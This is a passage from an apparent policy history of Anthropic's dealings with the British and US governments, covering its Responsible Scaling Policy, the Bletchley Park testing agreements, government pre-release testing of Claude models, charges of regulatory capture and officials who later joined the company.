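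Clifford's rule fits this smaller group better, though still imperfectly. Elon Musk's xAI was months old and had not yet released a model. Mistral was a young French company, and may have been invited partly for diplomatic reasons, since France was due to host a later summit. Anthropic's inclusion is easier to explain. It had Claude 2 on the market, it had already promised Britain access, and six weeks before the summit it had published the kind of safety policy that British officials were urging other companies to adopt.

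### The Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. It dealt only with catastrophic risks, meaning large-scale destruction that a model could directly cause. Terrorists or a hostile state might misuse the model, or the model might act on its own in ways its designers had not intended. The policy did not cover bias, privacy or lost jobs.

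Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Models that could do more harm required stricter security and stricter proof of safety. The company summarised the levels for the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling*.

| Level | What a model at this level can do | Examples in 2023 |
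|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Poses no meaningful catastrophic risk | A language model from 2018; a chess program |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but its information is too unreliable to use or no better than a search engine's | Claude and its competitors |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or shows low-level autonomy | None identified |
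| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined; probably much greater potential for misuse and autonomy | None |

A model's level depended on its abilities, so Anthropic had to test for dangerous abilities as its models grew. To reach ASL-3 because of misuse risk, a model had to give an attacker substantially more help than existing sources did. A model that recited a dangerous fact from a library book would still be at ASL-2, because the attacker could have read the book. Amodei's July forecast to the Senate about biological weapons amounted to predicting that models would reach ASL-3 by about 2026.

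The short definitions left a gap between ASL-2, where dangerous information is "not yet useful", and ASL-3, where the increase in risk is substantial. A model could plausibly fall between them by being slightly useful. Participants in the summit's session on misuse thought this had already happened. In the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries from the first day, the session's chair reported that GPT-4 and its equivalents made attacks "slightly easier" for unsophisticated people. Anthropic would presumably have put such a model at ASL-2, but its definitions don't settle the point.

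The most demanding part of the policy was a duty to pause. If Anthropic became able to build more capable models faster than it could meet the safety requirements for them, it had to stop scaling, delay deployment, or both. The policy usefully defined scaling to include better algorithms as well as more computing power. OpenAI was avoiding the word "scaling" for its own policy because it believed capabilities can jump without much increase in scale, and Anthropic's definition dealt with the same problem.

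In December, Kaplan told senators that the duty implicitly required a temporary pause in training. He thought this gave the company a strong incentive to solve its safety problems, because it could not resume training until it did. During a pause, researchers could use the most powerful models from the previous level to develop safeguards for the next one. Kaplan hoped that if every frontier developer adopted such a policy, competition would push them to improve safety instead of neglecting it.

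The incentive works only if somebody decides honestly when the pause should begin and end, and in 2023 that decision was Anthropic's to make. The company had adopted the policy unilaterally, judged its own models, and could rewrite the rules. It also had not defined ASL-4, because it considered that level too far from existing systems. That was reasonable for a first version, but a developer that writes the rules for later levels only as its models approach them will do so under commercial pressure.

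### Britain asks for safety policies

Before the summit the British government asked leading companies to set out their safety policies in nine areas, which it listed in the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). "Responsible capability scaling" came first. The others were:

- testing and red-teaming
- reporting and information sharing
- security, including the security of model weights
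- ways for outsiders to report vulnerabilities
- labels for AI-generated material
- research on risks
- monitoring for misuse
- controls on training data

The seven companies that replied were those that had signed the White House commitments in July, with Google DeepMind answering for Google. Anthropic first sent its answers in a letter dated 5 October, according to its *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*. The government released all the replies on 27 October, along with its own list of 42 good practices.

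The request was voluntary, and a company could answer it by describing whatever it already did. It was useful mainly because it let outsiders compare the answers. Anthropic had an advantage because it had published a finished scaling policy about two weeks before sending its letter. Kaplan later told senators that British officials had encouraged other developers to propose similar policies.

### How outside researchers scored the policies

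Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues rapidly reviewed the companies' policies in time for the summit. Fifteen researchers gave each company two points for every practice its policy clearly met, one for a practice it might meet, and none for a practice it did not meet, so the maximum score was 84. At least two people checked each score. The researchers left out Inflection, whose policy was a late addition.

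Nate Soares and Matthew Gray gave separate rankings in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The nonprofit believes smarter-than-human AI would probably be fatal to humanity, and Soares wanted to halt progress towards it indefinitely. He and Gray considered whether the policies were any good, while the fifteen reviewers checked only that the policies matched the government's list.

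| Company | Score against the UK's practices | Soares's ranking | Gray's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 1 | Joint 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 3 | 3 |
| Microsoft | 75% | 4 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 74% | 2 | Joint 1 |
| Amazon | 58% | 5 | 5 |
| Meta | 48% | 6 | 6 |

Anthropic came first or joint first every time. Its score of 82%, or 69 points, includes half marks for practices it possibly met. A company could get that score by clearly meeting as few as 27 of the 42 practices and possibly meeting the rest, or by clearly meeting as many as 34.

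Its lead was also narrower than it looks. Google DeepMind and Microsoft had 63 points each, so three practices that Anthropic met and they did not would account for the whole difference. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues found that both companies and OpenAI lost points mainly on responsible capability scaling, where only Anthropic had a published policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were still writing theirs, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's. Anthropic earned credit for finishing first, but a review a few months later might have produced a much closer result.

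Anthropic did worst on training data. The reviewers thought it had mistaken the question for one about its users' data, and so had not explained how it collected and audited the material it trained on. They also wanted it to share more information with governments and outside auditors, which Sunak was trying to arrange. None of the companies did particularly well in this area.

MIRI praised Anthropic's policy only in comparison with those of other companies. Soares preferred it to OpenAI's mainly because it seemed to take the possibility of ASL-4 more seriously, but he would have given every company an F. He argued that scaling was still the default and that even the most conscientious developers offered only vague conditions for stopping, which is a fair description of how the RSP worked. He wanted developers to stop scaling unless they could show a need to continue. Whether the RSP's approach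 is a serious fault depends on how close one thinks the danger is, and Soares thought it was close enough that any scaling was irresponsible.

Gray thought Anthropic and OpenAI had considered safe deployment most seriously, but he doubted that either could match Amazon's security. He called Anthropic "aspirational" on security, since it mostly advocated stronger controls, while the older companies could point to decades of practice. He also warned that written policies offer little to assess unless they contain something plainly wrong, and that a company's track record matters more.

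Later assessments also ranked Anthropic first, but with low scores. MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) reported that the monitoring group SaferAI gave Anthropic its highest mark, 35%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic the top grade, a C+.

### Two versions of the testing agreement

Countries, not companies, signed the Bletchley Declaration, the summit's best-known document. If Anthropic accepted any new duty at Bletchley Park, it did so in the testing session. The British government described that session in two papers, which differ on whether Anthropic accepted one.

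| | Statement on safety testing | Chair's summary of the summit |
|---|---|---|
| What participants did | "Recognised the importance" of collaborating on testing | "Agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models |
| What companies accepted | A responsibility to devise and conduct safety testing | To support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models |
| What governments accepted | They "plan" to invest in testing, depending on their circumstances | They "committed" to develop testing, depending on their circumstances |
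| When tests should happen | Before and after deployment | Before release |

The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) uses much stronger wording. In it, the UK welcomes "commitments" from the companies to allow testing by its new AI Safety Institute before deployment. But for details of the plan, the summary refers readers to the statement on safety testing, which contains no such commitment. The statement is the better guide to what everyone present could accept, because it sets out the session's outcomes. The chair's summary was the account of the host, which had every reason to report a success.

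Sunak used the stronger version in his closing remarks, the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). He announced a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release, and welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen Britain's "privileged access". UKTN (2023) reported straight away that it was unclear whether the plan was voluntary or binding. The opposition Labour Party promised that day to make testing compulsory if it won the next election.

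The UK Government's testing statement made each government responsible for ensuring that outsiders evaluate the models "developed within their countries". Anthropic developed Claude in California, so the United States was mainly responsible for testing it. As a country where people would use Claude, Britain could expect to receive the results, and it kept the right to protect its own citizens. But Britain's claim to conduct its own tests of Claude rested on the promise of access made that summer and on the looser wording of the chair's summary.

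Neither paper created a legal obligation. On the strictest reading, Anthropic had agreed to support independent testing of its next model and to work with the British institute so that this could happen before release. It had not agreed to a date, a minimum testing period or a particular level of access. It also did not have to wait for the results, publish them, or hold back a model that did badly. The RSP required Anthropic to delay a model in some circumstances, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the policy's rules.

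According to the UK Government's summary, several participants thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Others suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe before deploying it, or that governments should begin testing early in training, as Amodei had proposed to the Senate in July. The participants left these proposals for later summits. The British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, chaired the session on scaling policies. Her summary called company policies "just the baseline" and no substitute for regulation.

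### Claude 3 and the promise of testing

The AI Safety Institute, which grew out of Sunak's taskforce, aimed to be ready for the models that companies would release in 2024. Anthropic released Claude 3 that March. In April, *Politico* reported that the institute had not been able to test it before its release.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, summarised the report in its newsletter. According to the newsletter, only Google DeepMind had shared models with the institute before deployment, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to. It described Claude 3 as the most powerful language model then available to the public. Jack Clark told *Politico*, "Pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement." Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should have to follow only American rules. People at other laboratories worried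 about leaked secrets and delayed releases.

The newsletter's writers concluded that nobody should trust companies to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests. A reader objected that there might never have been a commitment, since the testing session had produced nothing specific. The writers then said more cautiously that the companies had probably made some kind of verbal agreement and broken its spirit, but had not broken a specific written promise. They also noted that none of the companies had responded to *Politico* by denying that an agreement existed.

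That judgement seems right for Anthropic. Claude 3 was clearly the next generation of its models, and releasing it without the institute testing it went against what Sunak had announced with Anthropic present. Anthropic had not publicly corrected him. But the testing statement did not require Anthropic to give Britain the model, and in the summary, the chair asked only for "independent" testing, which a private organisation could also do.

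Clark's explanation is harder to accept in full. The practical difficulties were real, as the arguments over weights and logs show, and the institute was only a few months old. But Google DeepMind had managed it, with a model that TIME later identified as Gemini Ultra. TIME also reported that the tests found no significant new risks. Google DeepMind's London headquarters may have made cooperation easier, but the testers worked through a chat interface and had little need to be in the same city.

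In UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024), the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote of "real engagement" from leading companies on testing before deployment, but he mentioned only one frontier model that his staff had tested this way. He had to say something encouraging because the institute could not compel anyone to cooperate.

### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In June 2024, two months after Clark's remark, Anthropic changed course and gave the UK AI Safety Institute a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch. The institute shared its results with the US AI Safety Institute. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called this a rare move and understood the model to be only the second that any developer had submitted, "despite developer promises".

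It is uncertain how much access the testers had. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that it was probably as shallow as possible, because Anthropic would otherwise have mentioned deeper access in its documentation. Anthropic had also described its research techniques for getting past a model's refusals as internal, which suggested that the British did not have them. This is inferred from what Anthropic did not say, but it fits TIME's account of testing by chat. Outside testers who can't get past a model's refusals may miss abilities that determined users later find.

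In August, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) access to models before deployment. US AISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, then tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October, as they explain in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The testing was joint only in a loose sense, since the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" of the model's biological, hacking and software abilities and of its safeguards, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024).

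TIME reports that the institutes found the model better than any other they had tested at software engineering tasks that might speed up AI research. Testers could also "routinely" get round its safeguards. The public learned this only on 19 November, four weeks after the model's release, when US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published their technical report. Anthropic may have seen the results earlier and acted on them, but the British institute often did not disclose whether companies had acted on its results.

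Still, the testing was close to what Sunak had described a year before. Two governments examined a new frontier model before its release and published their findings, including its weaknesses. Anthropic arranged the testing under voluntary agreements, and had faced no legal penalty for skipping this step with Claude 3. Labour had by then won the 2024 election, but TIME noted in January 2025 that the party had yet to introduce its promised binding rules in Parliament.

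In September 2025, Anthropic said that it was giving government researchers models at several stages of development, along with early safeguards to attack and internal security information, and that their findings had led it to change its defences (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). If this is accurate, British testers by then had far more than the shallow access that critics suspected in 2024.

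In September 2026, however, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) also reported that the company had declined the review. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the newspaper's claim that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute, but that claim overlooks Claude 3.

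## Whether Anthropic's presence shaped policy

Anthropic influenced a rule if the rule would have been different had the company not attended the meetings. Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, so the evidence is indirect. The case for influence is stronger if Anthropic asked for something early, few others asked for it, and the final text contains details that probably came from the company. On that evidence, Anthropic probably affected the form and timing of company safety policies. It had much less visible effect on President Biden's executive order or the creation of government testing.

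A match between a company's requests and a government's actions is not enough to show that the company influenced policy. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic wrote that many recommendations in the Trump administration's 2025 plan "reflect" its submission to the White House. That would be true whether officials borrowed from the submission or reached the same view on their own.

### The spread of company safety policies

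Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, and one of its stated aims was to set an example. Three months earlier, it had sent *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department. In it, Anthropic described "setting and demonstrating" voluntary standards as one of the three parts of its mission.

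The British government's October list of safety practices began with "responsible capability scaling", which resembles the name of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI was avoiding the word "scaling" at the time. The similarity is the best textual evidence of Anthropic's influence in any of the three cases, though British officials and Anthropic may both have taken the idea from outside researchers.

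OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes these and Anthropic's own policy as sets of "if-then commitments", which require a developer to add certain safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of capability. Later in May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish their own safety policies. In a statement after the Paris summit of February 2025, Anthropic put the number at over 16 and called its policy the first of its kind.

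OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already writing their policies in October 2023, so a few would probably have existed by the Seoul summit even without Anthropic. But British officials preparing for Bletchley Park would have had no finished example to show other companies, and those companies would have had less reason to hurry. Anthropic probably brought the policies forward by some months and made them more likely to follow the if-then pattern.

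The promises took longer to become law. In its February 2025 statement, Anthropic asked governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans. California did so that September with SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass it and similar laws in New York and Illinois.

Before SB 53, state senator Scott Wiener had sponsored a stricter California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Legislators would probably have tried again whatever Anthropic did, although a developer's support made it harder for other companies to claim that they could not comply. SB 53 leaves each developer to write its own framework and sets no point at which training must stop, so the most demanding part of Anthropic's 2023 policy, the duty to pause, did not become a legal requirement.

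### The October 2023 executive order

Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required some reporting by frontier developers. Anthropic had asked for something similar in its June comment to NTIA. It proposed a confidential registry where developers would give their national government details of large training runs before starting them, including the model's specifications, the computing infrastructure, the expected completion date and the safety plans.

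| Anthropic's request, June 2023 | The executive order, October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Register large training runs with the government in advance | Report planned and current training above 10²⁶ operations |
| Disclose testing methods and results, confidentially if necessary | Report the results of safety tests |
| Have agencies such as NIST set standards for testing | NIST to develop standards |
| Require outside red-teaming before release | No equivalent |
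| Halt deployment of models that are too risky and lack adequate safeguards | No equivalent |

The government therefore got much of the information Anthropic wanted it to have, but it got no power to stop a release. Companies reported to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* warned that the bureau lacked the resources to coordinate a response to what it learned. It also warned that the next administration might overturn the reporting requirement or that a court might strike down its legal basis, the Defense Production Act. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

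The overlap in the table is less impressive because others were asking for similar policies. According to the Benton Institute's *NTIA Receives More Than 1,400 Comments on AI Accountability Policy* (2023), Anthropic's submission was one of roughly 1,447. OpenAI had made the main point earlier. *AI labs' statements on governance*, a collection of company statements, includes OpenAI's view that major governments should have "insight about training runs above a certain scale" and Sam Altman's written testimony to the Senate in May 2023, in which he suggested licensing or registration. In July, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed tracking the data centres that could produce frontier models and checking the identity of customers who used large amounts of computing power (CNAS, 2023).

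Anthropic's list of recommendations also did not specify how large a "large" training run was. Nothing in it explains why officials chose 10²⁶ operations.

The case that the RAND Corporation, the research institute Jason Matheny runs, shaped the order is much better documented. The Republican senator Ted Cruz set out the evidence in a hostile letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Cruz cited a *Politico* report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, which contained the reporting duties. He added that the order included all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND researcher, had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

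Cruz called section 4 a plan to control speech, which is a poor description of a duty to report on very large models. But his account of RAND's role is more specific than anything known about Anthropic's role.

Critics can connect the two organisations through Matheny's seat on Anthropic's trust, which he took up a month before Biden signed the order. RAND told *Politico* that it had reviewed the appointment for conflicts of interest and that Matheny was a "financially disinterested trustee". The timing also supports RAND's case. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports that Alstott sent out a detailed licensing proposal in April 2023, five months before Matheny joined the trust, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. Anthropic did not share Alstott's enthusiasm for licensing, and Jack Clark wrote in June that he opposed it because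 it "looks like picking winners".

Even without Anthropic, the order would probably have contained reporting requirements. The company may have made them easier to adopt by saying it was willing to comply, but OpenAI had said much the same.

### Government testing of models

Two weeks before the White House meeting of May 2023, Anthropic asked Congress to increase AI funding for NIST, the federal measurement agency. *An AI Policy Tool for Today*, published on 20 April 2023, proposed an increase of $15 million over the previous year. NIST itself had requested $5 million more. Anthropic argued that regulators could not hold AI systems to a safety threshold without measuring them reliably. In VentureBeat's *As AI risk grows, Anthropic calls for NIST funding boost*, Clark presented the proposal as an easy first step that "doesn't require anything too wild".

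Anthropic had been calling for more NIST funding for some time, including in testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee. But NIST itself had also sought substantial budget increases in 2021, 2022 and 2023 and had not come close to getting them, according to AI Business' *Google-backed Anthropic Calls for More Public Funding for AI Standards*. Technology advocacy groups also urged Congress to support a NIST funding request, according to the references in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025).

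In November 2023 the Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, within NIST. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) puts its funding at $10 million for 2024/25 and its staff at around a dozen. The paper says people usually credit the idea to Britain, which announced its own taskforce in April 2023, the same month as Anthropic's proposal. Anthropic had asked for better measurement and for shared facilities where researchers could test AI systems, but the idea of a government institute that examines companies' models before release came more from Britain.

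The institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Anthropic's consent mattered because the institute could not demand access to a company's models. If Anthropic had refused, the institute would have lost access to its models but could still have tested OpenAI's.

In *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, treated the agreements as a sign that companies had convinced the government to regulate AI "in lockstep with" industry expertise. "Regulate" is too strong a word, because the safety institute had no regulatory powers. Araujo and colleagues report the milder and more convincing criticism that the safety institutes' closeness to industry has been productive but may affect their impartiality. Testers who need a company's permission have a reason to stay on good terms with it, as British officials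 had found in 2023.

Anthropic later asked for a law that would have reduced this dependence. In March 2025 it urged the Trump administration to keep the institute and to require testing before release for models that reached ASL-3, the level at which Anthropic's own policy requires stricter safeguards. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, lists both requests. Under such a law, government testers would not have needed Anthropic's permission, although the company's own classification of its models might still have determined when testing became compulsory.

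### Showing that rules could work

Anthropic could have been influential even where others had proposed a rule first. In 2023, few people outside a handful of companies knew how to build or test a frontier model, so a company could dismiss almost any proposed rule as impractical. A developer that had adopted the rule and was still releasing competitive models would be good evidence that it was practical. Academics and campaigners could not provide that evidence, even if the rules they proposed were equally sensible.

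Anthropic also gave officials some useful warnings about rules that would fail. It told NTIA that no developer could yet comply with a law requiring fully interpretable models, even though it considered itself a leader in interpretability and might have had an advantage under such a law. It described existing tests of AI models as an "incomplete patchwork". One test of social bias had taken eight researchers six months to build, and there was no working public version, so every developer that wanted to use it had to write the software from scratch. Companies could not have complied with an order to run a full set of reliable tests in 2023, because no such set existed.

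This is a good argument for consulting developers, and it helps explain why Anthropic's policy was useful to British officials before Bletchley Park. However, a company's policy shows only that it can afford the rules it chose for itself. When Anthropic published the RSP, it assured customers that the policy would "not alter current uses of Claude". Yew and Judge quote the assurance as a sign that such policies may do little to change companies' behavior. A legislator afraid of damaging the industry might find the assurance comforting, but it is weak evidence of what a strict rule would cost, because the expensive parts of the RSP would apply only to later, more dangerous models.

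### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to govern. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Evidence that Anthropic influenced a rule would therefore not be enough to show capture, because the rule might still serve the public interest.

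The researchers conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They spoke to academics, think tank staff and current or former congressional staff, among others, but to nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Experts in 15 interviews identified agenda-setting as a way companies influence policy, compared with 13 for lobbying and other direct advocacy and 10 for influence over academic research.

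Anthropic's RSP has been cited as an example of agenda-setting, along with the White House commitments. One expert feared that such announcements "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Officials may start from a company's detailed policy and spend their time improving it instead of asking whether they want something quite different. A former congressional staff member suggested that large companies may also want the law to require what they already do, because they would have to change little while competitors would have to catch up. SB 53 fits this description well, since Anthropic had been publishing a safety framework for two years when California made frameworks compulsory.

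Yew and Judge extend the charge, arguing that companies use the science of AI testing in two ways that support each other. Companies present their tests as rigorous when defending voluntary policies, but say the science is too young when resisting binding rules. Anthropic has done both. Its RSP describes tests as providing "strong evidence" about a model's abilities, while its 2024 response to SB 1047 cited the "nascency" of the science as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". Companies also help pay for the research meant to mature the field. Yew and Judge compare this arrangement to credit rating agencies, which were paid by the banks whose bonds they rated.

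Anthropic can reasonably reply that the two statements are compatible. A test may be good enough for a company that can replace it next month but not for a statute. Amodei adds that disclosure under transparency laws would give legislators the evidence to write narrower and better rules. Both arguments are weaker against a law that requires an agency to choose and update the tests.

Critics can also point to the timing. In June 2023 Anthropic told NTIA that outside red-teaming should be compulsory before advanced models are released, once good testers were available. In July Amodei asked senators for compulsory tests. Congress was not close to passing either requirement. When California was close to passing a bill in 2024, Anthropic called for restraint. A company that wanted credit for supporting regulation without the burden of it would behave in much the same way.

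After legislators amended SB 1047, Anthropic dropped its opposition and told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Its position has since become stricter. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported Amodei's call for "more serious and binding regulation", and Amodei says Anthropic will put substantial money behind its proposals. The company would have had little reason to ask for the government to have the power to block its own models if it had wanted only weak rules.

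Other critics make nearly the opposite accusation, that Anthropic wants rules too strict for smaller competitors to survive. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, repeated this charge in August 2026, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told *Politico* in 2023 that a licensing regime would entrench the few companies that could meet its demands.

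Clark had already rejected licensing on similar grounds. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, answered that rules for frontier models burden rich companies like Anthropic, not small ones. He is right about rules with a high compute threshold, such as the reporting duties in Biden's order. He is less convincing about licences, which could stop a start-up from ever becoming a frontier developer.

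Little wider evidence supports this version of the charge. Only three of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central government regulator, concedes that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors.

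Some of Anthropic's lesser-known requests are better evidence of self-interest. In the same comment to NTIA, it asked for guidance on how AI companies could cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law, opposed making developers solely liable for harm, and wanted the government to limit how much proprietary information they had to disclose. Each request would have reduced Anthropic's legal risk or protected its secrets, though each also has a respectable justification. For example, companies should be able to warn each other about dangers, and a developer can't foresee everything its customers will do.

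Most of the experts did not believe that American AI policy had been captured by early 2024, though many worried about the level of industry influence. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is more severe, describing the influence of AI companies as a growing threat to the rule of law. The charge that Anthropic engaged in agenda-setting in 2023 is plausible, because the company helped make its own kind of policy the standard one. It is harder to show that the public would otherwise have had better policy. Without the RSP, officials might have written stricter rules, or they might have had no rules to discuss.

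### Donor-funded fellows in Congress

*Politico*'s October 2023 investigation found another possible route for influence. Open Philanthropy, which had close personal ties to Anthropic, set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon paid the salaries of technology specialists who worked in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators who ran the AI Insight Forums with Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Photographs show at least two Horizon fellows at the first forum, which Clark also attended.

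Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest. He said fellows should not draft laws or brief lawmakers on subjects where their backers could benefit. Dustin Moskovitz, the foundation's main donor, had invested in Anthropic, so the concern is reasonable even if every fellow behaved properly.

Horizon replied that its programme did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their views on long-term risk. But Open Philanthropy wrote in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, though also that it valued ideological diversity. The senators' offices that commented said the senators made their own decisions or that the fellow had only a limited role in AI. Anthropic declined to comment on the record.

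Moskovitz promised to put any returns from his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. The Washington Examiner reported that in 2025 he transferred the stake, by then worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. These steps address the suspicion that he hoped to get richer, but they do less to address the suspicion that his foundation and Anthropic were pushing the government in the same direction.

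If the fellows were meant to obtain what Anthropic wanted, they had little success. Blumenthal proposed licences, which Clark had opposed. The three senators with fellows helped write the May 2024 roadmap, which left compulsory testing for committees to study. It is harder to dismiss Raji's main concern, that experts close to the foundation would draw attention to future catastrophes and away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Such agenda-setting could have helped Anthropic even if nobody was acting on its behalf.

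### Officials who later joined the company

Rishi Sunak, who hosted the Bletchley Park summit as prime minister, became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025. Matt Clifford, who helped plan the summit, later took a role at the company. Former British ministers must seek advice before accepting such jobs, and ACOBA, the committee that advised Sunak, published its letter to him.

The committee saw two main risks. Sunak had known much sensitive information, and people might think that Anthropic was buying access to the British government during intense lobbying over AI regulation. It considered the first risk limited because he had been out of office for 14 months and the government had changed. It found no suggestion that he had made any decision in the hope of a job, and did not think anyone could reasonably see the post as a reward. Sunak said that Anthropic contacted him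 after he had stepped down as leader of the opposition, and that he would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he had set up with his wife.

Sunak's permission came with several conditions:

- He could not use privileged information from his time in office.
- He could not lobby the British government for Anthropic or contact it on the company's behalf.
- He could not advise on bids or contracts involving the government.
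- His advice had to concern strategy, the world economy and geopolitics, and could not conflict with his work as prime minister.

Anthropic agreed in writing and said that other staff would handle its dealings with the government. Apart from the ban on using privileged information, the conditions ran for two years from the day Sunak left office in July 2024, ending in July 2026. More than half of that period had passed before the committee wrote its letter.

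The letter understates Sunak's earlier dealings with Anthropic. It records one roundtable with the company, at Downing Street in May 2023, and no private meetings. The Cabinet Office told the committee that agreements between Anthropic and the government came after his time in office. That is correct for formal documents such as the February 2025 memorandum on using AI in public services. But while in office, Sunak announced Anthropic's promise of access to its models and the testing agreement at Bletchley Park. These dealings are not evidence of favouritism, since he sought the same access from Anthropic's competitors.

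The Daily Beast reported that Anthropic's recruits from the Biden White House include Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly. Kelly's move is the most relevant to government testing, because she directed the US AI Safety Institute when it signed its 2024 agreement with Anthropic. The institute made an agreement with OpenAI at the same time, so she was probably not favouring a future employer. Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI policy team* found that most of the administration's leading AI officials went to universities and think tanks, though some joined the industry.

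Such moves can also affect officials still in government who can see where their predecessors went. One expert told Wei and colleagues that companies would compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules, because of those people's connections. Another pointed out that few credible leaders in AI policy were both independent of the industry and unlikely to join it after leaving government.

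## How far access depended on the administration in office

Anthropic had no legal right to any of its 2023 invitations. White House staff, the British prime minister and four senators decided whom to invite, and their successors were free to invite others. The company's voluntary commitments did not give it a right to be heard.

In 2023 Anthropic had a frontier model and the Biden administration was well disposed towards it, so the events of that year can't show which of these led officials to listen to the company. Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 allows a better test, because Anthropic remained a frontier developer while its relations with the White House became much worse.

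If access depended only on being a frontier developer, Trump's officials should have dealt with Anthropic on much the same terms as with OpenAI and Google. If it depended on political favour, Anthropic should have lost access while its rivals kept theirs, and regained it by pleasing the president. This comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's business also changed. By 2025 it was supplying the military, so it had more to lose and more to disagree with the government about.

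### Federal contracts and a missed dinner

Trump revoked Biden's AI executive order in January 2025, ending the reporting duties of every frontier developer. Nothing about the revocation suggests that the new officials had a grievance against Anthropic in particular.

Anthropic's government business grew in 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March the department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, and in July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In August Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for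 federal agencies, agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

Amodei also met Trump in July, at a summit on AI and energy in Pennsylvania. By that summer Anthropic worked more closely with Trump's government than it had with Biden's in 2023, when it attended meetings but no defence agency yet used Claude.

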